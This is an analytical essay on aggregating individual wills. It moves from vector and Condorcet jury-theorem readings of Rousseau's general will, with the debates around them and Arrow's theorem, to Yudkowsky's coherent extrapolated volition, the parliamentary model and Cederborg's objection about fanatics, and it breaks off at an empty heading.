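The assembly of five can be treated the same way, with one axis each for the dyke, the tariff and the festival. Anna's will is (2, 3, 2) and David's is (2, −3, −1). The lengths of the five wills total 18.3, but their vector sum is (10, 0, 4), with length 10.8. The two figures would be equal only if all five wills pointed in the same direction. The will of all and the general will can therefore coincide but usually don't, which fits Rousseau's "often". This reading handles the relation between the two wills better than the others that take his arithmetic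 literally.

However, it does so by changing the will of all. The general will is the same as before, since 10, 0 and 4 are the totals that netting gave for the dyke, the tariff and the festival. The will of all is now 18.3. This number measures how strongly people want things but not what they want, so an assembly couldn't follow it, even by mistake.

Someone also has to decide which wills are opposites. Azuma gives the example of one voter who wants better welfare for the elderly and another who wants it for the young. He says that their wills point in opposite directions, and that costs would rise sharply if a government ignored this and promised both. But the two aims conflict only if the budget is fixed. Otherwise they lie on separate axes, and (1, 0) plus (0, 1) is (1, 1), which represents the expensive promise that Azuma wanted to prevent by using vectors.

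Kato calls Azuma's account of the general will a complete misreading. He objects to Azuma's later claim that the general will is a database, because he thinks a database is only a collection of private wills and therefore the will of all. That objection doesn't apply to a vector sum, since the sum differs from the collection of vectors.

A more serious difficulty is that longer vectors count for more, so a few people with strong wants can outweigh a majority. Netting has the same problem. In *ルソー的民主主義の機能的理念型を求めて*, Takashima (2017) builds her own vector model of Rousseau's democracy and defines the length of a will as the person's influence over others, which depends partly on political resources. She considers that the model treats people equally because the same rule applies to everybody. But it gives influential citizens more weight, whereas Rousseau wanted every vote to count.

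In Takashima's model, two people with different aims each consider where their own will would lead if they started from the other's goal. Both arrive at the same point, the vector sum, which she regards as full agreement. When their aims are directly opposed, only the stronger side's surplus remains, which she likens to majority voting, where the losers' wishes vanish. She concludes that Rousseau may have wanted vector addition and settled for voting because nothing else was practical. This is speculation about his intentions, and the negotiations she describes would need much communication between citizens.

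Vectors can nevertheless explain why the differences should be many and small, if private wills point in unrelated directions. Suppose that each of 900 citizens has a common will of size 1 and a private will of size 3 whose direction is unrelated to anyone else's. The common wills add up to 900. The private wills largely cancel, because the sum of *n* unrelated vectors of equal size is typically only about √*n* times the size of one of them. Here the private wills add up to about 3 × 30, or 90.

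| How the 900 citizens are grouped | Common part | Typical private remainder |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 900 | 90 |
| Nine associations of 100 | 900 | 900 |
| One association of 500, the rest separate | 900 | 1,500 |

The table assumes that members of an association share one private will. The remainder then grows as the differences become fewer, until a single association's private aim outweighs the common interest. This closely matches the stages of decline that Rousseau describes. Smaller private wills would also leave a smaller remainder, as his word "small" requires.

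But the result depends on the private wills being unrelated, and keeping citizens from communicating doesn't ensure that. If 500 of the 900 were weavers who would all gain from the same tariff, their private wills would line up even if they had never met, and the remainder would be as large as if they had formed an association.

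## Condorcet's jury theorem applied to Rousseau, 1965 to 2011

In the vector reading, private wills cancel if they are numerous and point in unrelated directions, while whatever the citizens share adds up. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published a theorem in 1785 that describes a similar effect among opinions instead of wants. If many people answer the same question, their separate mistakes can cancel and leave the right answer.

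### The theorem of 1785

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between a right answer and a wrong one. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, and that this chance is more than one half. It also assumes that voters are independent, meaning that whether one voter is right doesn't change another's chance of being right. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

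Suppose three voters are each right 55 per cent of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.55³, or 0.166, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or 0.408. The majority is therefore right about 57 per cent of the time.

| Number of voters | Majority right if each is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
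| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

With 101 voters, an average of 55.5 vote right and 45.5 vote wrong. Each wrong vote cancels a right one, which leaves a lead of about 10 for the right answer. But chance typically moves this lead by about 10 in either direction, so the majority is wrong fairly often. With 1,001 voters, the average lead is 100 and the typical variation is 32. The lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, but the variation grows only with its square root, as the unrelated private wills did in the vector reading.

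The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* also gives a version for estimates. If people's estimates are independent and correct on average, the group's average approaches the true figure as the group grows. Suppose 100 citizens each estimate how high the next flood will reach, with a typical error of 10 centimetres. Their average is typically off by 10/√100, or 1 centimetre.

However, if they all rely on an old flood mark that is 5 centimetres too low, their average will also be about 5 centimetres too low. Asking a million people wouldn't correct this, because averaging doesn't cancel a bias that everyone shares.

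### Votes as judgments about the common good

The economist Duncan Black brought new attention to Condorcet's theorem in 1958, but he rejected the idea that elections have an independent standard of correctness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Barry was perhaps the first twentieth-century political theorist to affirm the theorem's importance for democracy, in *Political Argument* (1965). Hatch notes that philosophers since Barry have used the theorem to suggest that, under the right conditions, a majority of voters is likely to identify the common good.

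Grofman and Feld (1988), in *Rousseau's General Will*, developed this into an interpretation of the *Social Contract*. They found three ideas in Rousseau that Condorcet shared: there is a common good, citizens sometimes misjudge it, and an assembly's vote is the most reliable way to identify the common good if citizens vote for what they believe it to be. This reading fits Book IV, chapter 2, where Rousseau treats votes as judgments.

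A year later, in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron et al., 1989), the philosophers David Estlund and Jeremy Waldron each criticised this interpretation, and Grofman and Feld replied.

Grofman and Feld suggested that Rousseau might have known Condorcet's ideas through their mutual friend d'Alembert. But Estlund points out that Condorcet and d'Alembert became associated only in 1765, three years after the *Social Contract* appeared. He thinks Rousseau probably influenced Condorcet, who mentioned him approvingly in notes published in 1785. Rousseau therefore can't have been referring to the theorem, although it can still clarify his reasoning.

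The jury reading avoids one of the difficulties with netting. Under netting, the general will is the total of the private wills, so the two can't differ. The jury reading treats the total of the votes only as evidence about the common good, so the total can be wrong even if everyone has counted correctly.

This reading doesn't explain Rousseau's phrase "sum of the differences", though. If the citizens' errors cancel, their average estimate is right, but the errors add up to zero, as the private components do in Plamenatz's algebra.

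Rousseau's sentence also starts from private wills, whereas the theorem requires opinions about the common good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes jury theorems in which each voter judges only what is in his own interest. Under suitable conditions, a majority vote then reliably picks what is better for most people. These theorems start from private interests, as Rousseau does, but what is better for most people may not be in the common interest. In the assembly of five, the majority would favour the festival, which benefits Anna, Boris and Clara at the expense of David and Emma.

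### Voting in blocs

Grofman and Feld argued that factions do harm by reducing the effective number of voters. For example, if 101 citizens are each right 55 per cent of the time, but the members of each bloc all copy a leader who is no better informed than they are, the vote reflects fewer than 101 independent judgments.

| How the 101 citizens vote | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
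| All separately | 84% |
| In nine blocs of similar size | 62% |
| In three blocs of similar size | 57% |
| With one bloc of at least 51 | 55% |

This closely follows Rousseau's stages of decline. At the last stage, 101 citizens are no more reliable than one. Averaged estimates get worse in the same way. If the 100 citizens who estimated the flood form three equal blocs, the typical error of their average rises from 1 centimetre to 10/√3, or about 5.8 centimetres. If one bloc has 60 members and the other two have 20 each, the error is about 6.6 centimetres. This gives a reason for Rousseau's advice that if there must be associations, they should be numerous and equal.

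Some kinds of influence between voters do less harm. In *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, Pivato (2017) shows that a suitable voting rule still approaches the right answer as a society grows if the average covariance between voters, a measure of how far their votes vary together, becomes small. A growing town can meet this condition if its voters form more and more small clubs, but not if they stay in three blocs that grow with the town.

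Estlund objected that a bloc need not copy a leader. Its members could hold their own vote on what is good for the whole society and then all support the result. Each bloc would then be more reliable than its average member, which might make up for having fewer separate votes.

Grofman and Feld replied that this can't fully make up for the loss if all voters are equally competent and right more than half the time, because ordinary majority voting is then the best rule. But they calculated that dividing nine voters into three such blocs lowers the chance of a correct result by at most slightly more than two percentage points. The reduction is also small in a larger group. If 99 citizens who are each right 55 per cent of the time form three blocs of 33, each bloc is right about 72 per cent of the time and the final result is right about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent if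 they vote separately.

Most of the damage in the table therefore comes from copying a leader, and voting as a bloc does little harm on its own. In Grofman and Feld's worst case, a small faction controls a larger one, which controls a larger one still. Two people can control three, who control five, who control nine, and so on. The group is then no more reliable than its average member, however large it becomes.

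When competence varies, a faction can help. Grofman and Feld imagined nine voters, three of whom are right 90 per cent of the time and six 60 per cent. An ordinary majority is right 91 per cent of the time. If the three best judges form a controlling faction with two of the others, this rises to 94 per cent, but if five of the weaker judges take control, it falls to 68. The best rule weights each vote in proportion to the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the voter's chance of being right. This rule is right 97 per cent of the time. Rousseau, who wanted every vote to count, would hardly have accepted it, since a 2–1 majority of the three best judges could be overruled only by all six of the others.

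### Factions and private bias

Estlund thought the main problem was which question voters answer, rather than the number of effective voters. In Rousseau's account, members of a faction stop asking what is good for the state and ask what is good for the faction. Estlund cites the man in Book IV who sells his vote. Rousseau says this man answers a different question from the one he was asked, since his vote declares that a measure benefits some man or party. If voters answer different questions, the theorem doesn't apply to their votes.

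For example, if Anna, Boris and Clara ask only whether the festival is good for the three of them, they can all be right and the assembly still won't learn whether it is good for the town. Improving their judgment would only make them better at pursuing their own interests. Grofman and Feld agreed that factions can shift attention away from the general will, and considered this the worst danger.

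Estlund suggested another reason why it matters that factions leave fewer votes than men. People tend to lean towards their private interest even when they are trying to judge the common good. In a large assembly, these small biases can offset one another, but with only a few large factions there are too few opposing biases for this to happen. In a footnote, he offered this as another way to read the pluses and minuses.

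This is probably the closest the jury reading comes to Rousseau's sentence. The pluses and minuses come from private wills, as Rousseau says, but they cancel as errors of judgment. Suppose the assembly of five asks whether the tariff would be good for the town. Anna and Boris, who weave cloth, are biased in favour, while Clara and David, who sell imports, are biased against. If these four vote according to their interests, their votes cancel out and Emma, who has no stake, decides the result. If she is right 60 per cent of the time, the assembly is too.

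In a town with 400 weavers, 400 importers and 101 others, the others would decide. If each of those 101 were right 55 per cent of the time, their majority would be right 84 per cent of the time. If the biases were small, the weavers and importers would also contribute some judgment of their own, which is why, on this reading, the differences should be small as well as many. But 600 weavers would outvote 400 importers and 101 others combined.

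Biases may not balance. Suppose the five citizens' preferred dyke heights, from 1 to 5 metres, are their estimates of what the town needs. If it needs 3 metres, their errors cancel. If it needs 4, their errors are −3, −2, −1, 0 and 1, and the average estimate is a metre too low. Gaps from the average always cancel, but errors cancel only if the overestimates and underestimates add up to the same amount.

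### How competent Rousseau thought citizens were

Waldron raised a different problem. If voters are each right less than half the time, the theorem implies that a larger assembly is more likely to be wrong. (Dobrescu claimed that his integral had no such threshold.) With 1,001 voters who are each right 45 per cent of the time, the majority is almost certain to choose the wrong answer. A voter who tossed a coin would be right half the time, but prejudice can make people do worse, as Condorcet recognised.

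Waldron argues that Rousseau didn't share the confidence that Grofman and Feld attributed to him. In Book II, chapter 6, Rousseau calls the people a "blind multitude" who always want the good but don't always see it. These citizens ask the right question but still get the wrong answer, and under the theorem, majority voting can't correct that unless something makes them more competent.

A larger population may also make citizens less competent, because its problems are more complicated and it is harder to tell which interests everyone shares. Condorcet wrote that "a very numerous assembly cannot be composed of very enlightened men." Five citizens who are each right 60 per cent of the time choose correctly 68 per cent of the time. An assembly of 101 whose members are right 52 per cent of the time on average chooses correctly about 66 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the group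 of five.

Waldron considers four remedies. Condorcet proposed limiting popular votes to matters that people understand from direct personal interest, and Rousseau similarly reserved general laws for the people and left particular decisions to the government. Condorcet also proposed that the people elect a more enlightened assembly, but Rousseau rejected representatives. He relied instead on a legislator of exceptional wisdom, which Waldron finds hard to take seriously as a solution for real politics. The fourth remedy is discussion.

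In their reply, Grofman and Feld found most of these remedies plausible and added civic education, which both Rousseau and Condorcet had recommended. But it is hard to know whether any remedy has worked. *Does This Democracy Work?* argues that the quality of what goes into a democratic decision is as hard to evaluate as the decision itself. Measuring how often citizens judge the common good correctly would require already knowing the correct answers.

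### Whether discussion breaks independence

Grofman and Feld's 1988 article described voters as making up their minds "without any group deliberation", which matches the strict reading of Rousseau's ban on communication. Estlund answered that Rousseau says only that the general will would always result if citizens did not communicate, which leaves open that they could also find it if they did. In the *Letters from the Mountain* (1764), Rousseau also distinguishes voting from "opining", or stating one's view and giving reasons for it, and places opining before the vote. This is fairly good evidence that he expected some discussion.

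Waldron argued that discussion doesn't break the theorem's independence condition either. On his account, Anna's vote depends on Boris's if she votes for the dyke just because he does. If he persuades her with an argument, he changes her competence, and the theorem can still be applied to the competence citizens have just before they vote. Grofman and Feld replied that they had meant independence only in its technical sense, which doesn't exclude communication or shared knowledge. They conceded they had been unclear, but pointed to the limited evidence that deliberation improves decisions beyond the statistical effect of adding voters.

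Waldron is right that persuasion differs from copying, but persuasion can still make people's errors coincide. Suppose an engineer whose advice is right 80 per cent of the time addresses 101 citizens. When the advice is right, each citizen has a 75 per cent chance of voting correctly, and when it is wrong, a 25 per cent chance. Overall, each citizen is right 65 per cent of the time. If their votes were independent, the majority would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. But the majority almost always follows the engineer, so it is right 80 per cent of the time.

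If the same citizens had voted independently before the speech, each with a 55 per cent chance of being right, their majority would have been right 84 per cent of the time. The speech has made each citizen more likely to be right but the majority slightly less likely to be, although nobody has copied anyone else's vote.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any common influence can have this effect, including shared evidence and shared ways of thinking. Votes may still be independent given these influences. In the example, if the engineer is wrong, one citizen's error doesn't make another's more likely. But as the assembly grows, its reliability then approaches only that of the evidence its members share. Preventing discussion doesn't solve this, since citizens who never meet may still have read the same misleading newspaper.

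### Arrow's theorem and the general will

When there are more than two options, it may be unclear what voters are judging, even if they judge well. Suppose three citizens each rank three ways of protecting the town from floods by what would be best for themselves.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Build a dyke | Divert the river | Move the lowest houses |
| Boris | Divert the river | Move the lowest houses | Build a dyke |
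| Clara | Move the lowest houses | Build a dyke | Divert the river |

The dyke beats diverting the river, diverting the river beats moving the houses, and moving the houses beats the dyke, each by 2 to 1. Condorcet described such cycles in the same essay as the jury theorem. Kenneth Arrow, whose two orderings Runciman and Sen discussed, proved in 1951 that the problem isn't limited to majority voting.

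In the usual modern form of Arrow's impossibility theorem, no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking can meet all four of these conditions. The rule must work for every possible set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two. No single person's preferences may always decide the result.

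Grofman and Feld thought Arrow's theorem applied only to voting, and that a general will could exist even if every voting procedure reflected it imperfectly. But Estlund pointed out that the theorem covers any rule based on individual rankings, whether or not anyone votes. If the general will is the common interest, and the common interest depends on how each option ranks for each citizen, then the theorem applies to the general will itself. *The General Will and Social Choice Theory* (1992) makes the same objection.

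The table already shows this, because it records what is good for the three citizens, not how they vote. Measuring their interests more accurately wouldn't remove the cycle. If the common interest means what is better for everyone, there is no cycle, but there is also no answer, because no option is better than another for all three. The rule then violates Arrow's first condition, because it doesn't rank the options for every set of interests.

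Estlund suggested that Rousseau might reject that condition. Perhaps people whose interests are sufficiently opposed don't form a community. If so, their lack of a common good doesn't show that communities have none. This fits what Rousseau wrote in Book II, chapter 1, that no society could exist unless all its members' interests agreed on some point.

Estlund offered this only as an example and acknowledged that it requires an account of which sets of rankings belong to a community. Without one, the escape is circular, because if a community is just a group whose interests produce a common good, every community has a common good by definition.

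One way to avoid this circularity is to require everyone's rankings to follow a single scale. Suppose the five citizens want dykes of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres, and each prefers heights closer to his own choice. The 3-metre dyke then beats every other height in a majority vote, and the group's ranking is consistent. But this height is a compromise that only Clara wanted, and Anna would still be better off with a lower dyke and Emma with a higher one.

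Grofman and Feld's answer relied on the difference between judgments and wants. If citizens judge options by the same standard, larger differences in quality should produce larger majorities. If the dyke is a little better than diverting the river, which is a little better than moving the houses, the better option in each pair might win by 56 votes to 45. The dyke should beat moving the houses by more, perhaps 66 to 35. When all the margins follow this pattern, the majority's choices can't form a cycle.

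This is a good reason to expect fewer cycles among judgments, but it assumes a common standard to judge by. Grofman and Feld also argued that the public interest can depend on more than the interests of present citizens, such as the interests of future generations or the merits of a system of rules. That would avoid Arrow's theorem, but it moves away from Rousseau's claim that the agreement of private interests makes society possible. They accepted in any case that the public interest isn't defined for every choice, so they too gave up Arrow's first condition.

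### Whether there is anything to be right about

The jury theorem requires the right answer to exist independently of the vote, as a defendant's guilt exists independently of the verdict. In *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (*History of Political Thought*, 2011), Wyckoff argues that Rousseau's theory has no such answer. On this reading, Rousseau thinks the majority's opinion *constitutes* the general will, so that opinion can't be evidence of the general will. The majority also can't be wrong about it, whereas a jury can convict an innocent person.

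Rousseau says in Book IV, chapter 2, that being outvoted proves a citizen was mistaken about the general will. The jury theorem can't justify the word "proves". Suppose each voter is right 55 per cent of the time and both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the majority leads by *m* votes, the odds that it is right are (0.55/0.45)^*m* to 1. After a vote of 51 to 50, the majority has only a 55 per cent chance of being right, which would give a citizen on the losing side little reason to change his mind.

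But the same formula makes sense of Rousseau's advice, later in the chapter, to require larger majorities for more serious questions. After a vote of 61 to 40, the chance that the majority is right is more than 98 per cent. If the majority's vote constituted the general will, a lead of one vote would be as good as a lead of 21. Rousseau could have had other reasons for this advice, such as protecting minorities, but it fits better with treating votes as evidence of the general will.

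Rousseau's proviso about the qualities of the majority also counts against Wyckoff, as does his remark that a man who sells his vote doesn't extinguish the general will in himself. If the general will were just the majority's opinion, bribing enough voters would change it.

Hatch argues that the general will is a capacity citizens share, much as the judges of a supreme court share the power to decide cases. It is not simply the common good or simply the result of a vote. To exercise it, citizens must decide together and be guided by a shared conception of their common good. If a couple have the same idea of what is good for them, but one of them replaces the television without asking the other, they haven't made that decision together.

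Hatch compares the general will to the will of a person who wants to adopt the best diet. If the best diet is Mediterranean, then in a sense he wants the Mediterranean diet, but he hasn't chosen it until he works out that it is best. Similarly, the people want whatever laws serve the common good, but they have willed a particular law only once they have deliberated and voted for it.

This is a better account of Book IV than Wyckoff's, and it allows the jury theorem to apply. Whether a dyke would protect the town doesn't depend on the vote, so the assembly can be right or wrong about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard of correctness can even be something people have constructed, as long as they did so before the decision. A conception of the common good that citizens already share would qualify.

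Condorcet's theorem explains only why the assembly's decision might be reliable. If a small council were right more often, citizens would have the same reason to follow the council instead. Rousseau would still deny that the council's decisions were laws, because he held that the people must ratify every law in person. In Hatch's account, citizens must take part because otherwise the decision would not be their own, however good it was.

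## The coherence rule in coherent extrapolated volition, 2004 to 2026

In May 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the goal for a superintelligent AI. CEV starts from what people would want under better conditions, whereas an assembly can vote only on what its members want or believe at the time. Yudkowsky left aside how to build such an AI. Within two days he had changed his mind about part of the proposal, and he published the text with both versions in it.

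### Extrapolating one person

Yudkowsky explains volition with the example of Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and decides to take that box, but the diamond is in box B. His volition is to take box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Knowing more is the first of four corrections. The second is thinking faster or better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might prefer a much simpler way after another week's thought. The third is being more the person one wishes to be. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, but tells himself it is because Steve is dangerous. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his plan once his hatred had faded, his volition doesn't include killing Steve. The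 fourth is having "grown up farther together". People change one another's minds, so the AI has to predict how they would develop together rather than alone.

The AI would make these predictions from a detailed model of each mind, and some would be better than others. Yudkowsky describes their quality with three measures that he calls ad hoc. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he would want the banana only if he didn't get it. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. The distance is short for Fred's wish for box B, because he would agree at once that he wants it. It is medium if he would need long education and argument to see that he doesn't want Steve dead. At a long distance, he couldn't understand his own volition at all.

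Yudkowsky thinks that a human friend should extrapolate someone's volition only a short distance, because people predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering. He would let the AI extrapolate further, but it must not guess. If spread and muddle become too great, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. Where the future depends on decisions that humanity hasn't made yet, the AI should keep the options open and wait.

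### Agreement between volitions

The AI then compares people's extrapolated volitions. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many volitions that have little muddle or spread on the point in question, with no strong disagreement to counter it. Coherence rises as more people actively agree, and as they support their wish with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. People who don't care either way have no effect.

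Yudkowsky says that a strong, unmuddled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent, so the rule is not a majority vote. He gives no formula, but an example with made-up figures shows how this could happen. Suppose that 60 people out of 100 want something with a strength of 1, and that the AI halves this because their wish is muddled, so their support comes to 30. Ten others have an unmuddled objection with a strength of 4, so their opposition comes to 40. The remaining 30 people are indifferent. The AI then doesn't act on the wish of the 60. The ten still can't impose a wish of their own, because that would need coherence too, and the 60 might object.

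Multiplying strength by clarity is only one possible calculation and, like netting, it requires a common unit of strength. Yudkowsky doesn't say how the AI should compare one person's strength of feeling with another's.

The rule also favours inaction. Yudkowsky writes that it should be "easier to counter coherence than to create coherence". He calls what the AI does in response to coherent wishes its *influence*, and he requires more agreement the more of the future that influence would close off. If 100 futures are possible, ruling out one leaves people 99, while steering them into one takes away the other 99, so the AI needs less agreement to avoid a narrow range of futures than to bring one about. The amount closed off is a better test than whether an action prevents something, since one could describe almost any action that way.

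Distance, muddle and spread also weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably does justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have, a loss they couldn't undo.

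Yudkowsky gives several reasons why idealised wishes might agree more than actual ones. Some disagreements rest on mistakes of fact, which more knowledge would remove. Others rest on bad solutions to problems, or on impulses that people would rather not have. He adds that hatreds oppose each other, whereas people who love everyone want compatible things, so their wishes "add up instead of cancelling out". This last reason is weaker than it sounds, because people who love everyone can still disagree about what is good for everyone. For example, they could disagree about a question in Yudkowsky's own text, whether an AI should bring up infants to be ordinary adults or follow whatever an infant's own volition turns out to be.

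He writes that there may be no agreement, and so nothing humanity wants in this sense, in which case the AI must not force an answer. He would let the AI run a small search for a version that does produce agreement, trying different distances of extrapolation and two orders for the steps. If that fails, the AI should stop.

In a 2008 comment, Yudkowsky explained that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolated volition. Readers often took the name as a prediction that the volition would be coherent, but he said this wasn't guaranteed even for one person. If a person's volition could settle in several places, the AI should keep acceptable routes to them open and not choose between them itself.

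### The demoted rules and the 80 per cent

In the 2004 text, Yudkowsky changed his mind about the status of these rules. He had been treating CEV both as a way to ask people what arrangement they would want and as an arrangement they might live under, and he now separated the two. CEV was to be an "initial dynamic", the first procedure the AI runs, and its result could be a different procedure, a constitution or no AI at all. He moved the rules about coherence and influence to the "auxiliary dynamics", optional features of a later arrangement that he called a Nice Place to Live.

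Yudkowsky's reason was that if a rule protecting minorities lets a determined 10 per cent block a change, they can also block a change to that rule. An error by the programmers in the first version might then be permanent. He wanted a sufficiently strong win to be enough to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely, without a compromise. Such rules could still appear in the initial dynamic, but only if they didn't make it this hard to change.

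The second complication, which Yudkowsky admits, is that most people might not be kind when extrapolated. He asks what would happen if only 20 per cent were. The other 80 per cent might support a rule that anyone who owns computing power may do anything with it, including creating conscious beings and torturing them. The rule would disadvantage no existing people except the 20 per cent who care about fairness. The 80 per cent might also vote to exclude the 20 per cent from the process. He calls this "a real possibility".

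The two complications are connected, though Yudkowsky doesn't say so. Under the original rule, the 20 per cent would have had a good chance of stopping the torture, because their objection would be strong and clear and they would only be asking the AI to prevent something. If the rule is optional, they can't rely on it.

He still refused to protect them by writing a list of rights into the AI. If he wrote down ten rights, he said, he would get at least three wrong, and choosing the outcome beforehand would defeat the purpose of asking humanity. The programmers could only refuse to run the AI or appoint a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no.

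### Pizza toppings and juice

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a 2016 page on the explanatory website Arbital, restates the proposal. The AI should do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as it could, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It should do this to the extent that most of them would predictably want the same things.

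According to the page, nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, the standard example of what a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal might do to people. But they might never agree on the best pizza toppings. The AI should therefore protect people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings. If it found no agreement even about the paperclips, the programmers had probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate volitions.

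Arbital also describes two people who ask for juice when the AI can bring only one kind. The AI should bring a juice they would both like, if there is one. Otherwise it should find a juice that one of them likes and the other finds tolerable, and use a coin toss or something similar to decide who gets the juice they like.

The toppings and juice examples follow different rules. Disagreement about the toppings is a reason not to act, whereas the AI acts despite disagreement about the juice, using a compromise or a lottery to choose. The page presents both rules as ways of helping people without being "a jerk" but doesn't specify when each applies.

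The most natural way to reconcile the two examples is to consider what happens if the AI does nothing. People can each choose their own topping, so nobody loses anything if the AI leaves the matter alone. If the AI brings no juice, both people go thirsty. They agree on having some juice and disagree about which, like the drivers who all want a rule of the road. But their agreement doesn't establish that a coin flip should settle the matter. One of them might prefer to take turns, or to give the juice to whoever is thirstier, and the 2004 coherence rule provides no way to choose between these methods.

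The difference is important because many large decisions are like the juice example. A shared river or atmosphere can't be in two states at once, and leaving it alone is also a choice that helps some people and hurts others.

Arbital treats one person's conflicting wishes similarly. Suppose someone ordering pizza prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, a cycle like the one among the three citizens who ranked flood defences. The AI could ask him to choose from all three at once, give him the one he would enjoy most, or let him choose for himself and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. All of these seem more helpful than refusing to serve him, but they can lead to different pizzas.

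### A parliament of volitions

The Arbital page restores the protection for minorities that the 2004 text had made optional. In its example, most people probably wouldn't gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly opposes it should be able to prevent it. The page uses a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to show how a minority could have this much influence.

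Bostrom (2009) proposed the model in *Moral uncertainty* to help one person who doesn't know which moral theory is true. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is, so a theory with a 10 per cent probability gets ten delegates out of 100. The delegates then bargain and vote. In the version for CEV, each person has a delegate who represents their extrapolated volition.

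If the parliament decided by ordinary majority, 51 delegates could ignore the other 49. The delegates therefore bargain as if the vote were a lottery in which an option with 10 per cent of the votes has a 10 per cent chance of winning, although the option with the most votes actually wins. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty*, call this lottery "proportional chances voting" and base their preferred version of the parliament on it. It works like picking one delegate at random to decide everything.

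The pretence gives small groups something to trade, because the random dictator is the fallback outcome of the bargaining. Five animal-rights delegates out of 100 would have a 5 per cent chance of deciding everything. They could give up their claims on other questions, such as how to divide resources, in return for a ban on cruelty to animals. The other 95 would gain from this if they cared more about the resources than about the cruelty.

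Who receives a delegate also affects the result. Arbital includes all living people and leaves out animals and the dead, partly because only the living might otherwise fight over the AI. The page argues that if people would care about animals after enough reflection, their volitions will protect the animals. A commenter on the page replied that equal weight for living people isn't an obvious compromise. The rich might ask for weight proportional to their present influence, and parents of large families might ask for votes for future generations. Equal weights would also reduce the influence of many of the investors, researchers and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

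### Cederborg's objection

The lottery is dangerous if some people want to hurt others. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagined a few fanatics who think everyone else deserves to suffer as much as possible. Their delegates have a small chance of winning the lottery, so the other delegates must offer them something to change their votes. The worse the punishment the fanatics want, the more the others will concede to avoid it.

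Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. In his example, 1 per cent of people would like to create Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. The table applies this to 100 people, one of them a fanatic. It also uses an assumption that is not in Yudkowsky's example, that the fanatic values Hell for the others 50 times as much as using all the world's resources harmlessly himself.

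| Outcome | Worth to each of the 99 | Worth to the fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| The future that the 99 want | 1 | 0 |
| The fanatic uses all resources, harmlessly | 0 | 1 |
| Hell for the 99 | −100 | 50 |
| Random dictator | −0.01 | 0.5 |

The lottery gives each of the 99 a 99 per cent chance of 1 and a 1 per cent chance of −100, so its expected value is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. Letting the fanatic have everything is worth 0 to each of them, so they would prefer that to the lottery. Yudkowsky writes that the fanatics "can steal the entire future".

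They can demand all of it, but they wouldn't necessarily get it. The fanatic expects 0.5 from the lottery, so he would also accept slightly more than half the resources. Any share between that and the whole would be better for everyone than the fallback. If he valued Hell at 10 instead of 50, he would accept slightly more than a tenth. His final share depends on how the delegates bargain, which the model leaves open. Even so, he would lose an ordinary vote 99 to 1.

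Cederborg's own case is worse, because his fanatics want to punish others, not to gain resources. Suppose the fanatic would choose something worth −10,000 to each of the others. The lottery is then worth 0.99 − 100, or about −99, to each of them, and they would be better off agreeing to a guaranteed punishment worth −50. The fanatic would agree too if he valued the lesser punishment at more than a hundredth of the greater one. A superintelligence could presumably always think of something worse, so a group much smaller than 1 per cent could make the same demand.

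In a passage quoted in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Bostrom had wanted to stipulate that delegates don't engage in blackmail, but he had no full specification of what that would exclude. A fully specified ban still wouldn't stop Cederborg's fanatics, because they would vote for the punishment even if nobody offered them anything.

Cederborg (2025) points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that the problem is also more likely among people than among moral theories. It would be surprising if one of the theories a person half believes called for hurting another. Among billions of people, some are certain to want to hurt others, at least before extrapolation.

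Yudkowsky concluded that the random dictator must not be the fallback. He added that anyone who can't reliably notice such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't reliable enough to implement CEV.

### Attempts at a repair

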